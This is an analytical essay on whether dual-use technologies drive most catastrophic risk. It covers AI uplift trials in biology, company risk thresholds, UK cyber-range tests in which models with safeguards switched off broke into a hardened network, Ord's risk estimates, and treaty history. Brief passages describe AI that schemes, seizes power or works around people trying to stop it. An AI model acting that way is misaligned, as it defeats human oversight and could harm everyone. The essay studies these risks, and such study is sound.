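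The record is less informative than even this suggests. Synthetic biology, which automates the building of DNA, dates only from about the start of this century, according to Eden and colleagues, so earlier decades provide little evidence about people who have its tools. If only the last 25 years are relevant, the upper limit on the annual risk rises from under 4% to about 11%. If the risk is growing, it could exceed even that limit in the future, because the limit applies only to the past average. The Danzig study, quoted in CNAS (2011), draws a comparison with Russian roulette, in which many chambers of the gun prove to be harmless but some are loaded.

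Attempts are more informative than years without one, but there have been very few. Bleek knows of only two efforts by non-state actors to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon: Aum's, and the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, and botulinum poisoning doesn't, so neither effort could have started a pandemic even if it had gone to plan. No small group is known to have attacked with anything that could have caused a global catastrophe. This suggests that such attempts are rare, but it leaves almost no evidence about how often they would succeed.

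## Does AI bring dangerous skills within reach of more people?

Past groups that tried to make biological weapons failed largely because they lacked practical skill. If AI can supply that skill, their failures are a poor guide to what a similar group could do now.

### Faster invention and wider access

AI could raise the risk from other technologies in two ways. It could speed up invention, so that dangerous capabilities arrive sooner or become more powerful, and it could let more people use capabilities that only experts can handle today.

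In biology, faster invention depends mostly on *biological design tools*, AI programs that predict things like the shape of a protein or the effect of a mutation. Before 2020, working out the structure of one protein could take a laboratory years and hundreds of thousands of dollars. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has now predicted more than 200 million structures, as Transformer reports. The tools are not easy to use, and Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, got lost in AlphaFold's results. But an AI agent, a model that plans and carries out tasks on its own, can run such tools for its user, which could open them to people with less training. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, examines this combination.

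There is less public evidence about faster invention than about wider access. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research, in any field, was very low. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion, though this doesn't show that the risk was high. There is a more concrete sign in cryptography. The US National Security Agency has warned that discoveries by AI companies and possible advances in quantum computing are a "significant threat" to the systems that protect important information, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

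The expected harm from a technology is roughly the number of people able to attempt something terrible, multiplied by the chance that each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from one success. Most tools change one of these factors. AI might change several, which is why some people worry that it multiplies other dangers. If it doubled the number of people able to make an attempt, the success rate and the damage, expected harm would rise eightfold.

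By the same arithmetic, if one of the four numbers is close to zero, perhaps because hardly anybody can get the materials, raising the others adds very little risk. Most experiments so far have tested the success rate, which is the easiest of the four to measure.

### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is the help that a tool gives with a harmful task. Researchers often measure it as the share of people who succeed with AI divided by the share who succeed without it. A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference. The success rate without AI matters too, because doubling a one-in-a-million chance of success adds far less risk than doubling a 30% chance.

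Many tests don't measure uplift because they test the model without a human user. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of the biological risk evaluations at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on one such test, which asks about practical laboratory problems. The result shocked the team that built the test, but it only shows what the model knows. A beginner using the model might not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

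Companies also ask experts to try to get dangerous help out of a model, which is more realistic but relies on a few people's opinions. The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people the AI, withhold it from others, and compare how many in each group finish the task.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They paid 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions.

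The participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The participants received no instructions, only a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies that included some they didn't need.

The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups: 76 could use the internet but no AI, and 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

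| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Grew cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Core tasks, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

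*P* here is the chance of seeing an advantage for AI at least this large if AI actually made no difference.

The first row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had specified in advance. Only four people with AI and five without it finished the core tasks, so the trial found no sign that AI helped beginners complete the whole sequence. But with so few successes, the interval is wide enough to include AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of the rate without it or raising it by a factor of 2.6. The researchers had expected far more people to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

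The other results point towards a small benefit. People with AI grew cells about six days sooner, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks gives about an 86% chance that AI helps with a typical task. However, the researchers added the pooled analysis after the trial, and they did not adjust for testing several tasks at once. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a tenfold benefit is very hard to reconcile with the data.

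Over the eight weeks, participants who had the AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Why the result has aged

The trial started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August 2025. Companies have released much stronger models since. Whether this matters depends on what was holding the beginners back.

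In the DNA task, the AI was part of the problem because it often gave people wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Better models could fix that, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer such errors. Better models can't give people manual skill, but the lack of it was less of an obstacle than the literature on tacit knowledge might suggest, since more than half of the beginners without AI learned to keep cells alive.

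The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The participants had a stocked laboratory, had no need for secrecy, and never had to join the separate tasks into one project. But they couldn't study at home and had to stop after eight weeks, while a determined group could go on for years. The trial is good evidence of what beginners could do with mid-2025 chatbots, but it is weak evidence of what they could do in late 2026 and provides little evidence about trained biologists.

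### What the companies concluded

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone can run an eight-week trial on it. In 2025, several added safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that new models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, and called the decision precautionary.

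Failing to rule something out does not mean it was found. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic has since said its 2025 tests showed its older models could not yet give meaningful help with dangerous biological research. This is consistent with the trial. The company also said its current models can do more complex scientific work.

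Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can substitute for the rare experts needed to create new ones. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

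These are judgements rather than measurements. For Mythos 5.1, an earlier model, Anthropic's conclusion about the higher threshold relied heavily on a few experts, and the company disclosed no outside assessment of that conclusion. Outside assessment is possible, since SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risk, has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised its estimate of the chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. The company had discovered that its biological filters had been off for eleven months on platforms where about 50,000 contractors exchanged some 133 million messages with its models. A later check found no clearly malicious use. This is mildly reassuring about how many people attempt misuse, but someone planning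 an attack would probably not seek help on a platform where they work rating chatbot answers.

A month later Anthropic described about 35 potentially concerning research efforts found in 30 days of activity. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the users in the five published cases were working scientists, and that Anthropic could not tell whether they meant harm. These users already had the training that the beginners in the trial lacked.

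### Breaking into a network for $168

The evidence is much clearer for computer hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to break into. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with strong security and no planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older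 GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. Twelve successes in a row imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models had only a goal, and they worked out new techniques and built their own tools to reach it.

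The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to alarms. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in, although they still had no passwords. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

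AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so this isn't strictly an uplift study. That matters less when the model carries out the whole attack. A person with no hacking skill who could run GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards would have roughly the model's own success rate on a network like this. The remaining obstacle is getting such a model. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to have comparable skills during 2027, because they have been four to six months behind the best models. AISI put the gap at six to ten months in 2025, and it has also warned that the recent trend doesn't show whether open models will match the latest jumps.

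These models still have limits. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category. Breaking into one company is also not a catastrophe in the sense used here. To come close, an attack would have to disable power, water or food supplies across many countries for a long time.

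### Why biology is harder to test

A hacking test can include nearly the whole attack, because the attack happens on computers. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median price would cost about $2,000, and AISI can repeat them whenever a new model comes out. The biology trial took more than 20,000 hours of people's time and produced only nine successes on its main measure.

Biological work also requires materials, equipment and physical labour, which a model can't provide. Researchers can't let volunteers make a dangerous virus as a test, so they use harmless substitutes and leave out steps such as buying supplies secretly. Real attacks provide little evidence either. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, compared with a huge number of cyberattacks. AI-assisted cyberattacks are already common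 enough to count. The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though some of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognising them.

### Sceptics and worried experts

Sceptics about AI and biology can point out that beginners using AI models did no better in the main result of a laboratory trial, even though models were outscoring virologists on written tests. Knowledge was apparently not what the beginners lacked most. The motive to attack may be even rarer than the ability. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. A chatbot that makes beginners slightly more capable therefore seems unlikely to cause a wave of bioterrorism.

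This argument is good for small improvements but less convincing for large ones, because people with doctorates are an unusual group with careers to lose, and AI would give their skills to people who have not spent ten years acquiring them.

Experts who are worried think the large improvements are still to come. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that AI is making parts of an expert's judgement cheap and available on demand, across tasks that used to take years of training. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) claimed that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The trial is evidence against that claim for beginners, but the hacking tests show how quickly such a finding can become outdated. In April the best model could beat a weakly defended network three times in ten, and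 by December two models were beating a strongly defended one every time.

Beginners may be the wrong people to study. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about skilled people, such as a disgruntled virologist. Someone who can already do most of the steps needs help with only a few, and can tell when the AI is wrong. The trial's ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task could be too high or too low for skilled people.

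The sceptics were probably right about beginners in 2025. It is unclear whether they are still right in late 2026. Anthropic has decided to treat its models as past the lower threshold, which makes it hard to assume that nothing has changed.

### What trial would settle it?

A better trial would use current models, including agents that can run biological design tools. It would test beginners and trained biologists separately, each with and without AI. Participants would carry out one complete project with a harmless virus, including finding supplies and setting up equipment, and would have enough time for a reasonable number of them to finish. It would be alarming if beginners with AI did as well as trained biologists without it.

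It would also have to be much bigger. Suppose AI doubles the share of beginners who finish, from 6.6% to 13.2%. To have a 90% chance of detecting this by the statistical standard Hong and colleagues used, researchers would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as that study had.

Both sides should agree in advance on what would change their minds. A ratio close to 1, with an interval that excluded a doubling, would strongly support the sceptics. A ratio of 5 would support the worried experts, especially if a large share of the beginners finished. Either result would apply only to the models tested, so researchers would need to repeat the trial, perhaps in a shorter form, as better models appeared. They would also need to estimate separately how many people would want to use such skills for harm, and how well those people could work in secret.

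## Which large risks does the argument explain, and which does it miss?

The dual-use argument is about people who cause harm with useful tools, through malice or by mistake. Some of the largest risks that worry researchers arise in other ways. The table shows how well the argument explains six large risks.

| Risk | Does the harm need misuse? | Same capability for good and harm? | Does wider access add to the risk? | Fit |
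|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Yes, if deliberate | Yes | Yes, a great deal | Very good |
| Laboratory accident | No | Yes, often the same experiment | Yes, since more laboratories mean more chances | Good |
| Nuclear war | Yes, though a false alarm could prompt it | Partly: the physics is shared, but a warhead has no civilian use | Yes, but a few existing arsenals are enough | Partial |
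| AI that pursues its own goals | No | Yes | Somewhat, but one developer could be enough | Disputed |
| Climate change | No | The useful act itself does the harm | Yes, but each user adds very little | Poor |
| Natural hazards | No | No | No | None |

The argument only partly explains the risk of nuclear war. A civilian nuclear programme can help a state towards a bomb, but the United States and the Soviet Union both had bombs before they had nuclear power stations. Civilian benefits therefore don't explain the two largest arsenals, which make up almost 90% of the world's nuclear weapons (FJehn 2026, *Who shapes global risk?*). The main danger is also that a government will use its weapons as its own war plans describe, not that an outsider will steal a warhead.

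Climate change fits the argument even less well, because it is a side effect of burning fuel for ordinary purposes and there is no separate bad use to prevent. If "dual-use" also covered harmful side effects, it would include cars, cattle and cement, and the claim that dual-use technologies cause most of the risk would be nearly trivial.

The argument doesn't cover natural hazards, but the risk they pose is small. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by ÓhÉigeartaigh, cites an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. The estimate is based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived. The review also cites a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilisation has weaknesses early humans didn't have, so an estimate based on their survival may understate the risk today.

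### Disasters that need no malicious outsider

Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, which he illustrates with "easy nukes", is dangerous because a few people want to cause a catastrophe. He also describes three kinds of vulnerability that could lead to catastrophe even if nobody wanted one.

In a *Type-2a* vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s each superpower could retaliate even after a surprise nuclear attack, largely because its submarines were so hard to find. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a wide area, and nobody could detect a missile launch. The side that struck first would destroy the other and survive fairly unharmed, so each government would have a reason to attack simply because it feared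 that the other was about to.

In a *Type-2b* vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom imagines a world in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the combined emissions of drivers and factories lead to 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C.

Keeping a Type-1 technology away from the one person in a million who would use it could save civilisation. But screening out bad characters would achieve very little against a safe first strike or extreme warming, which depend on ordinary motives such as fear, money and convenience. Most normal people in the same position would be tempted to do the same thing.

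A *Type-0* vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk that devastates civilisation by accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test, Trinity, confirmed this in 1945. But in 1954 physicists miscalculated the yield of the Castle Bravo test, which shows that good physicists could get such calculations wrong.

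Bostrom reserves Type-0 for plain bad luck, where the people involved would have gone ahead even if they had all been cooperating. One example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter, although physicists think the chance of this is negligible. An ignited atmosphere is a less clear case. Suppose the calculations had shown a 1% chance of disaster, and settling the question would have taken another ten years. The Manhattan Project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom would class the resulting disaster as Type-2a because rivalry would have caused it, even though nobody intended it.

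A more practical example from biology is "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to efforts to create them. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that they feared such bacteria could get past the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If nobody had recognised this danger, a careful laboratory might have made them for good reasons.

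The dual-use argument partly explains a Type-0 disaster, because people would build the technology for its benefits. But if the first careful user were enough to cause the disaster, it would hardly matter how many people used the technology or what kind of people they were.

### Do dual-use technologies cause most of the risk?

Weighing each risk by its probability is a better test of the word "most" than counting the rows in the table, because splitting one risk into two would change the count. Ord's 2020 estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years are the best-known set that covers nearly all of these risks. The shares below come from adding his figures.

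| Ord's category | Estimate | Share of the sum | Dual-use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 53% | Disputed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 18% | Yes |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 18% | Unknown |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 11% | Some |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | Mostly |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | No |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | No |
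| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | No |

Engineered pandemics and nuclear war together make up only 18% of the sum. Adding AI brings the total to 71%. So on Ord's numbers, the claim that most existential risk comes from dual-use technology is true if unaligned AI counts as dual-use. If it doesn't, the claim is false, even if every unforeseen and "other" risk turns out to be dual-use, because the total would still be only 46%. (It certainly wouldn't be that high, since the "other" category includes hostile aliens.)

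Ord hasn't published newer figures, but in his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, he said that none of the main risks had moved very far. He thought the climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions were on a lower path than the worst scenarios assumed. Scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme warming less likely. He thought the nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and because the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026. He saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI. None of this changes the result. Even if the nuclear risk were ten times his estimate, nuclear war and engineered pandemics would still account for only 22% of the sum.

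The estimates are much less certain than the arithmetic. Ord warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA, in the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, suspects that even this makes them sound too precise. If the AI figure were 1 in 30 instead of 1 in 10, nuclear war and engineered pandemics would make up 28% of the total risk, or 55% if AI were counted with them. Whether dual-use technologies account for most of the risk would still depend on whether AI is counted as one, unless most of the unforeseen risks were dual-use too. If Thorstad is right that Ord's pandemic figure is far too high, the answer depends even more on AI.

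*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are of no use to governments. That may be right about setting policy, but the forecasts are still useful here for identifying the most important disagreement, which is not about germs or bombs.

The answer might be different for catastrophic risk in general, because nuclear war would probably count for far more than half a per cent if the question were about mass death instead of the end of humanity's prospects. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one model in which a nuclear war between the United States and Russia kills more than 5 billion people, mostly because smoke blocks the sun and crops fail. Another research team expects much less smoke and a milder outcome, but the share would probably still be far higher if they are right.

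### Is AI beyond human control a dual-use technology?

Ord doesn't say exactly what his estimate for "unaligned AI" covers, but MichaelA lists several possibilities. An AI might not try to do what its operators want, or it might try but make a catastrophic mistake. It might faithfully obey a malicious or power-hungry operator. Or it might do nothing wrong itself but make the world less stable, for example by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers. An AI that obeys a would-be dictator is clearly a dual-use tool, but one that seizes power for its own ends may not be a tool at all.

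If we leave out the unforeseen and "other" risks, about 61% of Ord's AI risk would have to be dual-use for "most" to be right. Ord writes mainly about an AI that takes control for itself, so misuse alone probably accounts for less than that.

There is a good case for counting runaway AI as dual-use. The skill in planning, persuasion and programming that makes an AI worth paying for would also make it dangerous. Companies build AI for its benefits and differ in how careful they are, and nobody knows how to reliably remove the harmful abilities while keeping all the useful ones. These points make up nearly all of the dual-use argument. The broad definition also includes accidents, which would cover a company losing control of its own product.

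The case against applying the argument to superintelligence is that the harm would come from the AI itself, not from a user. Unlike a germ or a centrifuge, an AI that pursued its own goals would choose what to do, and might work around the people trying to stop it. Torres counts a superintelligence as an agent for this reason. Checking customers' identities wouldn't protect against that kind of harm.

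Both descriptions can be right about the same system at different times. In his 2024 talk, Ord noted that language models, unlike the game-playing programs he had in mind when he wrote his book, were not inherently agents, although people could probably turn them into agents. By November 2025, according to the summary of his podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he described language models that had begun to seek goals and even to scheme as a result of further training.

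On balance, runaway AI seems to belong in the dual-use category, because people build the dangerous systems for their usefulness. It strengthens the claim that dual-use technologies are the largest source of existential risk. It gives much less support to the claim that the danger grows as more people gain access, because one bad mistake by a single well-run laboratory might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

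Bostrom's types help to explain why such a laboratory might go ahead. Type-2a, which includes the imagined decision to risk igniting the atmosphere, is a better match than Type-0 because the danger is hardly hidden. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. Ord worried in 2024 that a race between the largest technology companies would push their laboratories into riskier releases and make it harder for them to stop.

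### "Agents of Doom"

Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, thinks the literature has focused on the wrong people. In a 2021 article for the BBC, he blamed "Agents of Doom", his name for the powerful institutions that produce the dangers. CSER, the Cambridge research centre where he has worked, quotes his diagnosis of "secretive, unchecked, power". The armed forces of nuclear states, the fossil-fuel industry and the big AI companies have the means to end the world, which lone attackers mostly lack.

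The account explains nuclear war better than the dual-use argument does. FJehn points out that an American president can order a nuclear strike without anybody else's consent. The account also helps explain the Trinity test, which rivalry doesn't fully explain. Fear of a German bomb might have justified a gamble in 1942, but Germany had surrendered by the time of the test. Kemp told Wismayer, in *Humanity's Endgame*, that 100 randomly chosen Americans would almost certainly have voted against the test if they had heard about the possible danger to the atmosphere. That is a guess, and the calculations were reassuring by then, but he is right that very few people had a say in a risk that everybody shared.

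Climate change is the hardest test, and Kemp and Bostrom seem to contradict each other on it. Bostrom blames a great many individually insignificant actors. Kemp (2023), in a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, replies that ten countries account for more than 75% of all past emissions, and that the richest 1% of people emit more than twice as much as the poorest half of humanity. The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since a large country contains many millions of drivers and householders. His better evidence is that fossil-fuel companies have spent decades funding doubt about climate science and lobbying against limits. Kemp adds that cutting emissions would bring a net benefit once cleaner air and better health are counted, so not every country gains by leaving the work to others.

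If that is right, incentives between countries can't fully explain why governments have done so little, and lobbying explains some of the rest. But a policy that benefits a country overall can still be costly for its oil companies and miners, and a person with a petrol car still bears almost none of the harm its emissions do. Bostrom's explanation of why people emit and Kemp's explanation of why governments let them are both needed.

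The weakness of "Agents of Doom" is that it describes only who has dangerous technology now. Few actors control nuclear weapons, partly because the weapons are expensive and difficult to make. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, weak actors become the most likely source of a biological attack once such an attack takes few enough steps. FJehn, who mostly sides with Kemp, accepts that this might happen. The account also barely covers the risk of an accident in a small university laboratory.

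The two views are therefore less opposed than they appear. FJehn suggests asking who might build the doomsday button as well as who might press it. GPT-6.2 Astra is an example on a much smaller scale. Only a very rich company could have built it, but a run that broke into a hardened network typically cost $168. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) also argues for combining Kemp's approach with the study of individual attackers.

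### Several crises at once

Kemp's more radical objection is that no single hazard is an existential risk. He illustrates it with a story set in 2075, when the world has warmed by 4°C. After a hurricane hits New York, NATO starts spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. This raises international tensions, and a nuclear war follows. The war disables the cooling system, so temperatures rise rapidly once the smoke clears. Meanwhile, a modified smallpox virus escapes from a laboratory during a hurried evacuation. The survivors can't rebuild modern industry because earlier generations have used up the easily reached fossil fuels, and eventually they die out.

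The story is speculative, but it shows how one catastrophe could make another more likely, which a list of separate probabilities leaves out. Suppose that a nuclear war and an engineered pandemic each have a 1 in 100 chance. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. If a war would raise the chance of a pandemic to 1 in 5, by wrecking hospitals and leaving laboratories unguarded, the chance of both rises to 1 in 500. Terrorists could also raise the chance of a catastrophe that they couldn't cause alone. FJehn cites research by Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman, who found no group able to destroy the world but thought that a group could sabotage a mission to deflect an asteroid.

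In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. In his scenario, no AI tries to take over the world and no single actor dominates it, but AI still causes many separate harms, including disinformation, cyberattacks, easier access to weapons and lower wages. These harms come from misuse, accidents and gradual changes that nobody in particular causes. He argues that together they could do far more damage than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps enough for an existential catastrophe. He claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study.

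Combined-crisis accounts are best at explaining why the same shock might ruin one society and not another. Kemp thinks that a more equal and cooperative world could have survived the conditions in his story, and the dual-use argument explains little about that kind of resilience. But combined-crisis accounts are hard to test, because almost any disaster can be fitted into a long enough chain. ÓhÉigeartaigh also notes that even several catastrophes together would be very unlikely to kill everybody. And these accounts still involve dual-use technology. The climate sprayer, the nuclear weapons and the altered virus in Kemp's story all depend on it, and without them his survivors would have had only the heat to deal with.

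## How well do treaties and export controls separate peaceful from harmful use?

The argument about powerful dual-use technologies assumes that nobody can reliably block the harmful uses while allowing the good ones. Governments have been trying to do that since 1945, through treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and through export controls.

Treaties and export controls have used two kinds of rule. A *control list*, such as the EU's list of dual-use exports, sets conditions on particular items. A *purpose-based rule* forbids a use, such as poisoning people, whatever the item. Lists are easier to check, since a machine is either on the list or not. But a ban on poisoning people still applies when someone invents a poison that isn't on a list.

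### The 1946 argument against relying on inspection

In early 1946 the US government asked a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson, with a board of advisers under David Lilienthal, how the world could keep atomic energy peaceful. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* the advisers unanimously rejected a plan for every country to renounce the bomb and for inspectors to catch any that cheated. They considered much of peaceful and military atomic work "interchangeable and interdependent", so a country could legally do most of what a bomb required, and only its good faith would stop it from going further.

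The advisers also had practical objections. Guarding a single enrichment plant of the kind then in use would take about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They doubted that good scientists would want such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind and would not know to look for new processes. Countries that suspected their rivals of cheating would also have a reason to cheat.

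*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) proposed that an international agency own and run every dangerous nuclear operation, including uranium mines and the reactors that make plutonium. If anyone else opened a mine, that alone would be a "red light", and nobody would have to prove what the owner planned to do with the uranium. This was clever, because it is easier to establish who runs a mine than what they intend. But the plan required the United States to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons and the Soviet Union to let outsiders run its mines. The Soviet Union refused an American version of the plan later that year, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

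### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, left the dangerous steps under national control. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, describe it as a bargain between countries that have nuclear weapons and countries that don't. Those without them promise not to acquire them and accept permanent inspections. In return, they get help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will eventually disarm.

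The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out checks known as *safeguards*. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the material on site, and leave behind cameras and tamper-evident seals. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Wood and colleagues explain that safeguards are meant to detect cheating early enough for other governments to intervene, and to deter it by making detection likely. Safeguards can't physically stop a country from making a bomb, so they depend on enough warning and on governments willing to act on it.

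India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and called the test a peaceful explosion. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to sell listed nuclear equipment only under certain conditions. In 1992 the group extended its controls to dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools.

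The test also spurred Pakistan's weapons programme. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for the European enrichment company Urenco, copied its centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan. Wood and colleagues recount that he later sold designs and parts to Iran and Libya. This made him a new supplier, and export controls work best when there are few suppliers.

Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections at the sites it declared, while running a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Inspectors discovered how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then wrote an Additional Protocol that gives it wider access, but signing it is voluntary. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

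Even so, the record is much better than people once feared. In 1963 President Kennedy thought 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason. Several countries gave up the idea of building bombs under American or Soviet protection and pressure, and bombs are expensive.

### Why reactor fuel is most of the way to a bomb

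In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which can't. *Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238. Most power stations need about 5% uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer more than 90%. Reactor fuel is closer to bomb material than those percentages make it seem.

Natural uranium contains 7 useful atoms for every 993 unwanted ones. Enriching it until 5% of the atoms are useful removes 860 of the unwanted ones and leaves 133. At 60%, about 5 remain, and reaching bomb grade means removing about 4 more.

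This count is a simplification, since some of the useful atoms end up in the waste and the work per atom varies. The physicist Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that a plant has actually done 71% of the work needed to make bomb-grade uranium when it reaches 5% enrichment, and 97% when it reaches 60%.

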